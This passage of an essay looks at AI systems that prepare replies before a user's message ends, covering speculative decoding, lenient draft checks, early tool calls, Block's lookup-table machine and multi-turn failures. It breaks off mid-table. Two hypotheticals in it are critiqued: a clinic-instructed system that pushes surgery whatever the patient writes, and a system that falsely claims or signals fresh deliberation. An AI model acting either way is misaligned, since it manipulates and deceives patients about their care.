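For α = 0.8 and five drafted tokens, this comes to about 3.7 tokens per check. If the draft model takes a twentieth of the target's time per token, drafting five tokens adds a quarter to the time each check takes. The text then appears almost three times as fast (3.7 ÷ 1.25). At this acceptance rate, even an endless draft would yield no more than five tokens per check on average, so making drafts match the target more closely helps more than making them longer.

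By 2026, the best systems did better than that. LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* describes a draft model that writes a block of tokens at once. The technique made a large open model, Qwen 3.5 397B, more than 4.3 times as fast on coding problems. It made a much smaller model 3.2 times as fast on coding and 2.2 times as fast on open-ended chat questions, where the next word is harder to predict. Xiaomi uses the technique to run one of its models at over 1,000 tokens a second.

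### From a draft model to a guessed question

All of this assumes that the person's message has already arrived. Wang and colleagues removed that assumption in *Don't Wait to Reply*, published in July 2026. Their system works as follows:

1. While the person reads and types, the model lists the two or three messages it considers most likely.
2. For each one, it writes the reasoning and reply that it would give, and records the probability of every token it writes.
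3. When the real message arrives, drafting stops, even in the middle of a sentence. A small embedding model picks the guessed message closest to the real one.
4. The main model scores the matching draft again, with the real message in place of the guess.
5. The system keeps the draft up to the first rejected token, and the model continues live from there.

The same model writes and checks the draft, so p and q differ only because of the message before the reply. q(x) is a token's probability after the guessed message, and p(x) is its probability after the real one. The earlier table can describe the knee patient if the model would name infection first 70% of the time after "What are the risks?" but only 50% of the time after the patient's real question. The model becomes more likely to name bleeding first because of the blood thinner itself, and more likely to name clots first because patients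 often have to pause blood thinners before surgery.

Picking the closest guess doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the choice depends only on the messages and not on the draft's contents. Two other features of the method do weaken it.

### Two departures from the exact rule

After a rejection, Wang and colleagues' algorithm skips the remainder step and draws the next token from p, continuing from the accepted tokens. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this shortcut an approximate variant that is also widely used. In the example, the check rejects "infection" in 20% of cases because the draft proposes it too often, and the fresh draw picks it again half the time. Its share rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, while bleeding gets 0.26 and clots get 0.14.

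An exact version would need the draft's probabilities for every possible token at the point of rejection, but the algorithm stores only the probability of each token it wrote. It could probably recover the rest with one more pass, using the guessed message and the accepted tokens, so an exact version would need little extra computation.

The other departure is lenience, which multiplies the acceptance probability by a factor ℓ of at least 1:

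min(1, ℓ × p(x) / q(x))

Wang and colleagues set ℓ to 5 in their experiments. For "infection", 5 × 0.5 / 0.7 is about 3.6, so the word always passes, as do the other two. Any lenience of 1.4 or more would have the same effect. The check then accepts the whole draft, so the reply follows the probabilities for the question the patient didn't ask.

| First risk named | infection | bleeding | clots |
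|---|---|---|---|
| Live reply to the real question | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Exact check | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| No remainder step | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Lenience of 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both departures push the reply towards the answer to the expected question, but only up to a limit. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias had already suggested lenience as an option. They wrote it as a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks q, so their 0.2 corresponds to Wang and colleagues' 5. At that setting, no token can appear at more than five times its proper probability. Without the remainder step, the limit is just under six times, because a fresh draw can add to what the check accepted.

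The factor of five applies to every token separately, so it compounds over a sequence. Suppose six tokens in a row are each a fifth as likely after the real question as after the guessed one. All six are certain to pass, but the whole sequence is 5⁶, or 15,625, times less likely after the real question than after the guessed one.

Lenience can also make a reply end too soon. Models mark the end of a reply with a special token, which the check treats like any other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the draft has covered infection, clots and stiffness, and that a reply to "What are the risks?" would stop there 60% of the time. After the patient's real question, the model would stop there only 10% of the time, since it would usually go on to bleeding. The exact rule keeps the figure at 10%. With a lenience of 5, the check accepts the ending in five out of six drafts that contain it,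 so the reply stops without mentioning bleeding about half the time. A lenient check can therefore pass an answer that is true but omits the important point.

### What the simulations found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a language model plays the user. In 20 Questions, the system must identify a secret object by asking yes-or-no questions. AgentClinic is the diagnosis test described earlier. In IN3, the user makes a vague request, and the system must ask for the missing details. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B.

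| | 20 Questions | AgentClinic | IN3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 401 | 214 | 420 |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 78.3% | 35.5% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy, reasoning after each message | 81.1% | 46.7% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy with preparation | 82.7% | 47.4% | 83.7% |
| Delay, reasoning after each message | 2.15 s | 2.56 s | 3.04 s |
| Delay with preparation | 1.03 s | 1.43 s | 2.32 s |
| Real message among the guesses | 97.9% | 58.1% | 35.8% |
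| Matching guess present and chosen | 97.9% | 55.1% | 26.6% |

Preparation cut the delay on all three tasks, and cut it more where the user's message was easier to guess. On IN3, the embedding model also missed about a quarter of the correct guesses. The accuracy gains are too small to mean much. On AgentClinic, the improvement from 46.7% to 47.4% amounts to one or two patients out of 214, and some of the other models did slightly worse with preparation. Preparation seems to have halved or nearly halved the wait on the two easier tasks without measurable harm.

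The delays come from a simulated clock. It counts only the tokens the model writes after the message arrives, at an assumed 100 a second, and leaves out the time for the check. It also uses an assumed typing speed of about one token a second, and a person who types faster would wait longer for the reply.

The method saved more time late in a conversation than early on, because by then the topic had narrowed and the model's guesses and reasoning had become steadier. In a clinic, preparation will probably save the least time on the patient's opening question.

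To test the effect of wrong guesses, Wang and colleagues ran 20 Questions with a deliberately incorrect reply as the only guess. Accuracy was still 83.0%, but the delay was 2.56 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds with no preparation at all. The difference corresponds to about 40 more tokens per turn. Most likely, the system kept the opening of a draft meant for the opposite answer, and the model then needed extra reasoning to correct it.

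It is harder to judge whether a lenience of 5 is harmless. Raising the lenience shortened the delay with no visible loss of accuracy, which surprised Wang and colleagues. They suggest that the tokens a check should reject usually have such different probabilities under the two messages that even a lenient check catches them. This explanation fits 20 Questions, where "yes" and "no" lead to opposite reasoning. It is less reassuring for two questions that differ only in a condition, because the probabilities of many tokens will then change by less than a factor of five.

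Another of their results also suggests caution. When the model drafted its AgentClinic replies from an empty message instead of a guess, accuracy was 43.7%, three points lower than in the run with no preparation. With an exact check, the source of the draft can't affect accuracy. The drop is only six or seven patients and could be chance, but a check that accepts some drafts it should reject would produce this kind of loss.

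Studies of ordinary speculative decoding give stronger evidence against loose checks. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of relaxing the rule on 12 pairs of target and draft models. At the loosest settings, each check accepted 1.34 times as many tokens on average, but the texts were 1.54 times as long, which offset most of the gain. A minority of bad pairs drove that average, since the median text grew by only 8%. Accuracy losses were more widespread, reaching two points or more in 198 of 300 comparisons. In one of the worst, a relaxed rule nearly halved the number of checks needed on competition mathematics but cut the model's accuracy from 70% to 23%.

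Wang, Xu and colleagues trace the extra length to tokens with low probability under the target model. After such a token, the model tends to reason for longer, sometimes until it has no room left for an answer. The researchers did not test a plain lenience factor, and their drafts came from other, mostly much smaller, models. Draft models that closely matched the target caused little lengthening. If a model drafts its own reply after correctly guessing what the person will say, the draft should match the target very closely, so lenience is probably safe. Lenience is riskier when the guess is wrong, which is when a clinic most needs the check.

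### Drafting while the person is still speaking

In a spoken conversation, the system can begin drafting a reply before the user finishes the sentence. *PredGen* (Li and Grover, 2025) describes a voice assistant built for a single user's own computer. The assistant receives the user's words in small pieces, drafts a reply based on a prediction of the whole request, and turns the first sentence of the draft into audio. With each new piece, it checks the draft and rewrites whatever no longer fits. If the first sentence passes a final check after the user stops speaking, the audio can play almost at once.

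Li and Grover compared three checks. The exact check accepts tokens only while they match the model's first choice. A looser check accepts any token among the model's top three. In the third, the model judges whether the draft's first sentence is consistent with the request, and accepts all of it if so. The table gives the wait before the audio starts and, in brackets, the answer quality. Quality is a score out of 10 for the two chat collections and the share of correct answers for the two tests.

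| Requests | No drafting | Exact check | Top three | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lmsys, chat | 0.73 s (8.23) | 0.37 s (8.23) | 0.26 s (8.23) | 0.31 s (8.23) |
| MT-Bench, chat | 1.23 s (8.27) | 0.76 s (8.27) | 0.61 s (8.22) | 0.50 s (8.07) |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1.56 s (83%) | 1.37 s (83%) | 0.63 s (80%) | 0.78 s (80%) |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 1.67 s (50%) | 1.12 s (50%) | 0.36 s (50%) | 1.11 s (50%) |

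The exact check helped least with mathematics, where a draft can't anticipate numbers that the user hasn't yet spoken. The knee patient's question poses the same problem, because the words that change the answer come last. A draft based on "What are the risks for someone" would very likely need rewriting, and the exact check would trigger the rewrite. The model's own judgement is a weaker safeguard here, because the model could reasonably accept a first sentence about infection as consistent with a question about risks on blood thinners.

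Most of these checks also discard everything after the first mismatch, even if it is still good. Li and Grover also tried a method that corrects a draft in place. If the draft gives Alice three apples and she should have two, the model changes the number and keeps the rest of the sentence. This requires extra training, which cost them under $500. On the knee question, such a method could add a point about bleeding and keep a sound paragraph on infection.

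*RelayS2S* (Mai and Liang, 2026) takes a greater risk, because it lets the user hear part of the draft before the main model has replied. It pairs a small speech model with a slower, stronger language model. When the small model predicts that the user has finished, it splits into two branches. One branch receives no more audio and writes the first five words of a reply as fast as it can. The other keeps listening, updating every 160 milliseconds, and stops playback if the user interrupts. Five words take about two seconds to speak, which usually gives the stronger model enough time to write the rest.

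The system has no live reply to compare the opening with, so a trained classifier estimates from the small model's internal state whether those five words make sense in context. If the score is too low, the system waits for the stronger model. On recordings of real voices, with GPT-4.1 as the stronger model, the average wait fell from 748 to 269 milliseconds, and the quality score fell from 4.70 to 4.67 out of 5.

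The classifier still let through about a fifth of the bad openings. These made up 5.4% of the openings that the system spoke, and the stronger model recovered the reply in 63% of these cases. It is instructed to correct mistakes aloud, with a phrase such as "wait, I mean". People correct themselves the same way, but the patient has still heard the mistake. If the patient pauses after "What are the risks" and then adds "for someone on blood thinners", the drafting branch can't take the addition into account, and the listening branch can only cut the audio short. Mai and Liang caution against medical use without safeguards, such as a stricter threshold or openings with no substantive content.

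*Decode Before You Hear* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more cautious design for speech models that listen and speak at the same time, in one-second steps. The method, Speculative Listening, uses the spare time in each step to draft the output for the next one, assuming the user will be silent. When the real audio arrives, the model checks the draft against it.

The next second of audio left the output unchanged in 95.3% of steps, so the assumption is less crude than it sounds. This doesn't mean that the models predicted 95% of what people said, because the right output is often to keep listening, and one more second of speech doesn't change that. Of the changes that did occur, 88% began at the first token, where most of the models decide whether to speak. The method therefore drafts an alternative version that starts from the second most likely first token. It also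 keeps earlier drafts, which helps with long outputs that develop over several seconds.

Speculative Listening cut the delay before a reply by 73% on average. Across the four models that Bian and colleagues tested, delays fell from between 417 and 1,089 milliseconds to between 74 and 241, close to the usual gap between human speakers. The check follows the exact rule, so in principle the replies don't change. With high-precision arithmetic, the output matched the ordinary output token for token in nearly all sessions. With the coarser arithmetic used in the main tests, rounding sometimes changed which of two close candidates the model chose, though the quality scores barely changed.

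### Acting before the person has finished

Many AI systems also use tools, such as a database search or a booking form, and can call them early in the same way. A wrong action may have lasting effects, so Qwen Code works ahead only on a copy of the user's files. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts tools by hand into two groups. Tools that only read information can run while the user is still speaking. Tools that change something wait until the user has finished and the model has stopped revising its plan. Until then, the model can alter or cancel any call it has prepared. Processors similarly hold back speculative writes to memory until the writes are certain to be needed.

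With a commercial speech model from OpenAI, the method cut the time for multi-step assistant tasks from 7.6 to 4.4 seconds, while accuracy fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. On questions that needed several searches, it cut the time from 4.5 to 3.6 seconds, and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.0%. Small models that Hooper and colleagues trained for the method ran about twice as fast and lost 1 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Holding back the risky tools prevents premature actions, but a half-heard request can still lead the model to reason in the wrong direction.

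In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues apply the idea to any slow step in an AI system's work, including the wait for a person's answer. In one test, two AI players play chess, and the waiting player guesses the opponent's move and starts analysing the resulting position. With three guesses per turn, one was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. Guessing a single step ahead can save at most half the time, because at best two steps run at once.

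Discarding a wrong chess analysis wastes only computation, but Ye and colleagues say the same approach would do harm when deleting records or placing orders. They would limit early action to steps the system can undo by working on a copy, restoring a saved state, or making up for the mistake afterwards, such as with a refund. Making up for a mistake is weaker than the other two, since a refund compensates the customer but doesn't undo what happened.

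For the knee patient, the system could safely look up the medication list as soon as it hears "What are the risks", and would then have found the blood thinner before the sentence ends. It should not reserve an operating slot on a prediction that the patient will agree, even if it can cancel the booking later, since someone else may lose the slot in the meantime. Reading can have effects too, because a request to another hospital for the patient's records gives that hospital information that nobody can take back.

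### What the check compares

A perfect check ensures that preparation doesn't change how the model replies, so it also preserves the model's mistakes. In the AgentClinic runs, Qwen3.6-27B missed the diagnosis in 53.3% of cases when it reasoned after each message, and an exact check would have preserved that error rate. If the model wrongly treats a certain blood thinner as safe to take on the day of surgery, p contains the mistake, and a draft that repeats it will pass the check.

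The check also can't detect anything that influences the draft and the live reply equally. If the clinic's notes omit the patient's kidney disease, the information is missing from the context for both. If the clinic has instructed its system to favour the operation, that instruction is present during both drafting and checking. A closing sentence that recommends surgery then has almost the same probability after the guessed question as after the real one, and the check accepts it nearly every time. Text that ignores the question passes most easily, because p and q hardly differ. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean either that the system guessed the question well or that its answer would have been much the same whatever the patient asked.

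## Responsiveness: does the reply depend on the question?

A reply is responsive if it would have changed appropriately had the person said something relevantly different. This depends on how the system would have answered other questions, so reading a single reply is not enough to establish that it is responsive.

The definition needs its qualifications because not every change in wording should change the reply. "What are the risks?" and "What could go wrong?" should get the same answer. If the patient writes, "My brother says this operation is perfectly safe. What are the risks?", the list of risks should stay as long as before. A system that shortens it to agree with the brother is responding to the patient's words, but in the wrong way.

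A responsive reply depends on what the person said. People easily confuse responsiveness with speed, relevance (being on topic) and personalisation (depending on who the person is). The table compares three possible replies to "What are the risks for someone on blood thinners?"

| Reply | Fast | Relevant | Personalised | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored paragraph on infection, clots and stiffness | Yes | Yes | No | No |
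| The same paragraph, with the patient's name and age added from the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live answer on bleeding and on who decides whether to pause the drug | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A reply can be correct without being responsive. Suppose the surgeon who wrote the stored paragraph happened to include a sentence about blood thinners. This patient gets what they need, but only by luck. The next patient asks about the risks for someone with diabetes and gets the same paragraph.

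### A machine with a reply to everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined stored answers taken to their limit. His target was the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The view grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block's argument runs as follows:

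1. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is enormous but finite.
2. A large and clever team with enough time could therefore list all the ones in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. After each new message, it looks for conversations that match everything so far.
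4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

Block concludes that the capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

One objection is that the same argument would credit any machine's intelligence to the people who built it. Block answers that a machine with its own methods of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children's intelligence is theirs although their parents produced it. But if the machine with stored conversations makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that particular conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant games are no evidence that he is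 brilliant.

Block also compares his machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because an intelligent person is speaking at the other end. That person hears the question, but with the machine, "no causal signals from the interrogators" reach the people who devised the replies, because they finished their work before the conversation began.

A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than, as Block does, to its internal processes. Block's own discussion offers some support for this view. He grants that a machine finished last year couldn't respond as a person would to a question about the latest news. He replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't either, so ignorance of current events doesn't show a lack of intelligence. That seems right, but a castaway who hears the news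 can then discuss it, while the machine can do so only if its makers foresaw it.

The best-known objection is that the machine is impossible. Block takes an old estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. He also describes a smaller version, which stores a single reply to each thing the person might say. Only the person's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, which still gives 10⁷⁵⁰ branches by the same figures.

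Some researchers in artificial intelligence would exclude Block's machine by definition, since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid combinatorial explosions. Block answers that these researchers concede his point, because their definition makes intelligence depend on how a system arrives at its replies.

Logical possibility may be enough for a philosopher, but a clinic has to store its answers on real hardware. The experiment with precomputed answers described earlier used 150,000 stored questions, one for every seven billion of Block's meaningful sentences. Most of those sentences have nothing to do with knees, but the gap shows why a real store has to treat many different questions as the same.

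Block himself suggests that a practical machine could save memory in a similar way, by combining a modest set of stored conversations with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. That program imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It could have given the same reply to someone whose father had died that morning. The trick saves memory by ignoring most of what the person said. People still found the program convincing, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

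### When the thinking has to happen

Block's machine has little or no intelligence, but it is perfectly responsive by the definition above. It gives different replies to questions about blood thinners and diabetes, and each reply fits its question. A system can therefore be responsive without thinking after the question arrives.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), short for "Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle" and "Giant Lookup Table", Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses consciousness and asks where a lookup table that talks like a person would have got its entries. Programmers use lookup tables to save time when a program runs. A program that needs the products of numbers from 1 to 100 can multiply each time, or it can store all 10,000 answers in advance, but somebody still has to do the multiplication. Yudkowsky argues that the entries in the talking table could hardly be right by chance, so some process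 that did the equivalent of a person's thinking must have produced them. The table's replies therefore trace back to a mind somewhere else, as they do with Block's radio.

Preparation therefore moves the thinking earlier and requires more of it, because a table has to contain the results of thinking about every question, while a live system thinks only about the one it is asked. The surgeon who approved the clinic's paragraph may have thought harder about "What are the risks?" than any live system would, but nobody preparing this patient's answer thought about blood thinners. The thinking can happen at any time, as long as it covers the question the patient asks.

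### The argument that timing is irrelevant

This suggests a defence of prepared replies:

1. All that matters about a reply is how well it fits what the person said.
2. A strictly checked draft follows the same probabilities as the reply the system would have written live.
3. So the person loses nothing when the system prepares its reply.

The statement about checked drafts is a theorem, but most real systems don't meet its conditions. Systems with stored answers usually send one when the new question is similar to an old one, and a reply can pass a lenient check even if it ends before mentioning bleeding.

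A defender can fairly answer that this is a reason to check strictly, and that the argument implies near-matches are bad because the reply fits badly. But then an operator can't use the theorem to defend a system that runs a looser check to save time.

Even an exact check misses anything that influences both the draft and the live reply. The preparation itself can be such an influence, for example if it has filled the model's notes with predictions about this patient. To find out whether preparation left the patient worse off, the clinic would have to compare this system with one that had made no predictions.

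### People also plan before the question ends

Defenders of early preparation can point out that human speakers constantly prepare replies early. Bögels, Magyari and Levinson (2015), in *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question*, recorded the brain activity of 24 Dutch speakers during a quiz. Some questions gave away the answer early, such as "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" Others put the clue last, as in "Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?" On average, people answered 640 milliseconds after the end of early-clue questions and 950 milliseconds after the end of late-clue questions.

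The recordings showed that planning began about half a second after the clue, when electrical activity changed, mostly in areas that people use to produce speech. This change was weaker in a second group, who only had to remember the questions. With an early clue, planning started about 2.4 seconds before the question ended. A change in brain rhythms at about the same time suggested that attention was moving away from listening, so people may understand the rest of a question less well once they start to plan. This fits a point in *Working Together* (2018), a review of research on conversation, that listening and planning both need mental capacity and should be hard to combine.

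Some evidence puts planning later. *The use of content and timing to predict turn transitions* (2015) describes experiments in which people did a second task, such as tapping a finger, while they listened and spoke. Their tapping got worse mainly in the last half second of the other person's turn. Bögels and colleagues point out that in one of these experiments people named a row of pictures, and what they said didn't depend on what they had just heard. The quiz is probably a better guide to how people answer questions, though it has limits too. *The role of answer content and length when preparing answers to questions* (2024) also reports early preparation, but warns that laboratory questions contain clear clues and natural conversation is much less predictable.

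People also seem to hold their answers back. Torreira, Bögels and Levinson (2015), in *Breathing for answering*, measured breathing in seven Dutch conversations. When people breathed in before answering, they usually did so just after the question ended. This timing suggests that they start answering in response to the last part of the question, even if they planned the content earlier. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* (2023) similarly found that speakers prepare their speech movements later than they plan their words.

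Given these findings, it is acceptable for an AI to start drafting in the middle of a question if it waits for the end before it replies. The findings don't justify settling the reply before the person has begun to speak, because the quiz players planned from a clue they had heard. They also don't show how well people change a plan. The clue in the quiz arrived either early or late, but it never overturned an answer that the first half of the question had suggested. The ending of "What are the risks for someone on blood thinners?" does overturn the answer suggested by "What are the risks".

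In spoken conversation, the usual gap between turns is too short to plan even a single word, so people have to start planning early or leave an awkward silence. An AI in a typed chat doesn't have this excuse, because a patient at a keyboard won't read anything into a two-second pause. But an AI can draft in a separate process without listening less carefully, so the danger begins when it commits to an answer.

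### Models that commit too early

Once a system sends an answer, the answer becomes part of the conversation and influences what the model writes next. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm this can do, using 15 language models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took 600 tasks from existing tests and split each into small pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per message. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Jay would need three hours if none melted, but melting cuts his gain to 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs five.

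Scores averaged 39% lower when models received the task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The rewording didn't cause the drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original scores. The models lost little ability. Scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

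Conversations scored lowest when the model answered early. On the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first proposed a full solution in the first fifth of the exchange and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues didn't control when a model made its first attempt, so harder tasks could account for some of the gap. They attribute the lower scores to the model filling in missing details with guesses, then relying on those guesses after the user has supplied the real details. A final message repeating everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached when given the whole task at once.

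Those models are now old. The committee that gave the study an award at a leading machine learning conference discussed this but considered the conclusions still relevant to newer models, according to *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026). A follow-up by two of the original researchers and a colleague, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), supports this only in part. It distinguishes between details the user reveals late, details the user changes, and switches to a related task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT 5.5 completed correctly.

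| | School mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two details revealed late | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details changed | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six events | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The patient's blood thinner would be a late detail if it came up in a second message. Late details now do little harm in mathematics but seem to do a lot in web research. Chance may explain part of the drop in web research, because the model did better with all six events than with late details alone. There were only 100 research questions and 50 software tasks.

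Other 2026 results are less encouraging. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split 414 tasks into pieces, much as the original study did. Across eight models, including a version of GPT-5.6, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. The difference from GPT 5.5's results probably comes from the larger number of pieces and the inclusion of smaller models. Programming was an exception, and two models stayed at 85% or above however the conversation went.

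Their main experiment tested ideas that the user mentions and then rejects. For example, a user who has asked for the price of four bags considers buying two, then decides to stay with four. The correct answer doesn't change, but such rejected ideas lowered accuracy by a further eight points. In about 60% of the new errors, the model's final answer contained the rejected idea.

The usual explanation is that models stay too close to what they have already written. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed conversations, and it attributed 70% to 90% of them to the model's earlier replies. The final answer tended to resemble the previous one just as closely in successful conversations as in failed ones. Models apparently continue from their earlier reasoning without checking whether it was sound.

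Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree. They regard an early guess as a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness. They argue that people express themselves incompletely, that a model may take someone's next remark as approval of its guess, and that better training alone can't close the gap because the information is missing. This doesn't fit the original experiment well, since each simulated user had the complete task to reveal, and the models did well when they saw all the pieces together. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. It looks as though developers can largely train models not to commit to an early guess.

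Models can also recover from some wrong starts. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models had to ask for the information they needed to solve a logic puzzle. Those that asked a wrong question first and a right one second scored within 10 percentage points of those that asked a right one first. The comparison leaves out models that never found the right question, but it suggests that a wrong question is easier to recover from than a wrong answer.

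A prepared reply can therefore do harm even after its own exchange is over. Suppose the patient sends "What are the risks?", gets the general paragraph at once, and then adds that they take blood thinners. Checking the next draft exactly against a live reply can't remove the first reply's influence, because both would follow from a conversation that contains it.

The defender can reply that the harm comes from sending an answer early, and that an unsent draft has no later effect. This is true if the system deletes its wrong guesses. A system that keeps them in its notes with the remark "the patient did not ask this" may run into the problem with rejected proposals. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested users' proposals, not a system's own guesses, but deleting the guesses loses nothing and is clearly safer.

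### A partner who can be moved

Some philosophers would say a reply can fit the question and still fall short of genuine conversation. Hans-Georg Gadamer, in *Truth and Method* (1960), held that in a genuine conversation neither partner decides the outcome beforehand. Both follow the subject where it leads and put their own opinions at risk. His examples of talk that falls short include oral examinations and some conversations between doctors and patients, in which one side finds out what the other thinks without opening its own view to correction.

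P. F. Strawson drew a related contrast in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) between treating someone as a partner in a relationship, whom one can thank, resent or argue with (the participant attitude), and seeing them as a case to manage, treat or cure (the objective attitude). He thought someone with a wholly objective attitude towards another person can talk and even negotiate with them, but can only pretend to reason with them.

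Suppose the patient writes that their father died of bleeding after surgery, and that they would rather live with a sore knee than take that risk. A partner open to persuasion would count this as a reason against an elective operation and might stop recommending it. The system whose clinic has told it to favour surgery would express sympathy, explain how surgeons control bleeding, and recommend the operation. Each sentence of its reply would fit the patient's message, but the system would have recommended surgery whatever the patient wrote.

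The defender can accept this and say that a reply fits only if its conclusion fits too. Block's machine, if built correctly, would contain a conversation in which the father's death changes the advice. A critic might answer that still nobody takes in what the patient said. That is true of Block's machine and of the surgeon's stored paragraph, but a strictly checked draft is closer to the two-way radio. The model processes the patient's actual words before sending any of the draft, and can discard all of it in response. If a language model is incapable of Strawson's participant attitude, its live replies lack that attitude as much as its prepared ones do.

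The defender therefore seems to be right that drafting a reply early is not in itself a problem. The patient loses nothing if their words can still change the whole draft, including its conclusion. A position the clinic fixed in advance fails this condition, even when the system writes every word live.

Some positions should be hard to change. A good surgeon won't tell a patient to stop a blood thinner without involving the prescribing doctor, however much the patient pleads. But because the surgeon knows what the rule is for, if the patient says the prescribing doctor already told them to stop last week, the surgeon can see that the situation has changed and call that doctor to confirm. A system that only repeats the rule doesn't respond to what the patient said. It should at least pass the message to someone who can act on it.

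## Honesty about how and when a reply was made

A reply can answer the patient's question properly but leave them believing that the system has just weighed their case, when it actually sent a paragraph written last spring. Whether this is dishonest depends on what gave them that belief and whether the truth would have mattered to their decision.

### Four sources of a false impression

The clearest case of dishonesty is a false statement about how the reply was made. If the system answers the question about blood thinners with "I have just thought carefully about your question", followed by the stored paragraph on infection, clots and stiffness, a reasonable patient would wrongly infer that it had considered their medication after they mentioned it. The statement can also be false of a live reply, if the model answered immediately without reasoning. A speculative draft that has passed an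 exact check is harder to classify. The model processed the patient's real question before sending anything, but it did most of its reasoning while they were still typing, so it may have thought carefully even though it is false to say it has just done so.

A misleading signal creates a similar belief without words. Typing dots suggest that someone is composing a reply now, and a pause suggests that the system needed the time to prepare it. Reasoning that scrolls up the screen suggests that the system is working through the problem as the patient watches. These inferences are all false if the system is about to send a stored answer. Dots that appear while a system is checking a draft are accurate enough.

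Not mentioning that a reply was prepared is different, because most patients probably have no belief about when a chatbot composed its words. If the stored paragraph appears instantly, they may even guess that it was written in advance. But they will assume that the system took their whole message into account, since people normally expect this of an answer. That assumption is true if the reply addresses what they asked, but false if the system matched their message to the wrong question. A patient who asked about blood thinners and got an answer that didn't mention bleeding may then draw the worse conclusion that blood thinners make no difference.

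The patient can also get out-of-date content that the system presents as current. If a stored answer from March gives the waiting time for surgery as six weeks, and it is now fourteen, the patient will infer that the wait is still six weeks and may turn down another clinic as a result. This false belief is about the waiting time, not about how the reply was made. A live reply can contain the same mistake if the model relies on an old file.

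This can happen without any intention to deceive. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened some of ChatGPT's thinking times on 10 January 2026 because users preferred faster replies. It accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting as well, and restored it on 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who chose "Extended" got less thinking than they had before under the same label.

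### What people read into a delay

Patients can't see whether a system is thinking, so they may judge by how long it takes to reply. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how a delay affects people's opinion of the replies. They presented the experiment at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

The 240 participants were adults in the United States who already used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person completed three tasks with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o and could send it as many messages as they liked. Some people did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others did advice tasks, such as comparing a promotion with a new job offer. The researchers' software randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds and held back the start of every reply for that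 long, so the wait had nothing to do with the question. Once a reply began, it appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone.

The software requested each reply immediately and kept the text in memory until the time was up. In the 20-second group, GPT-4o had probably finished most of its replies before the person saw any text.

| Delay before each reply | Average rating for thoughtfulness, out of 7 | Participants who noticed a delay |
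|---|---|---|
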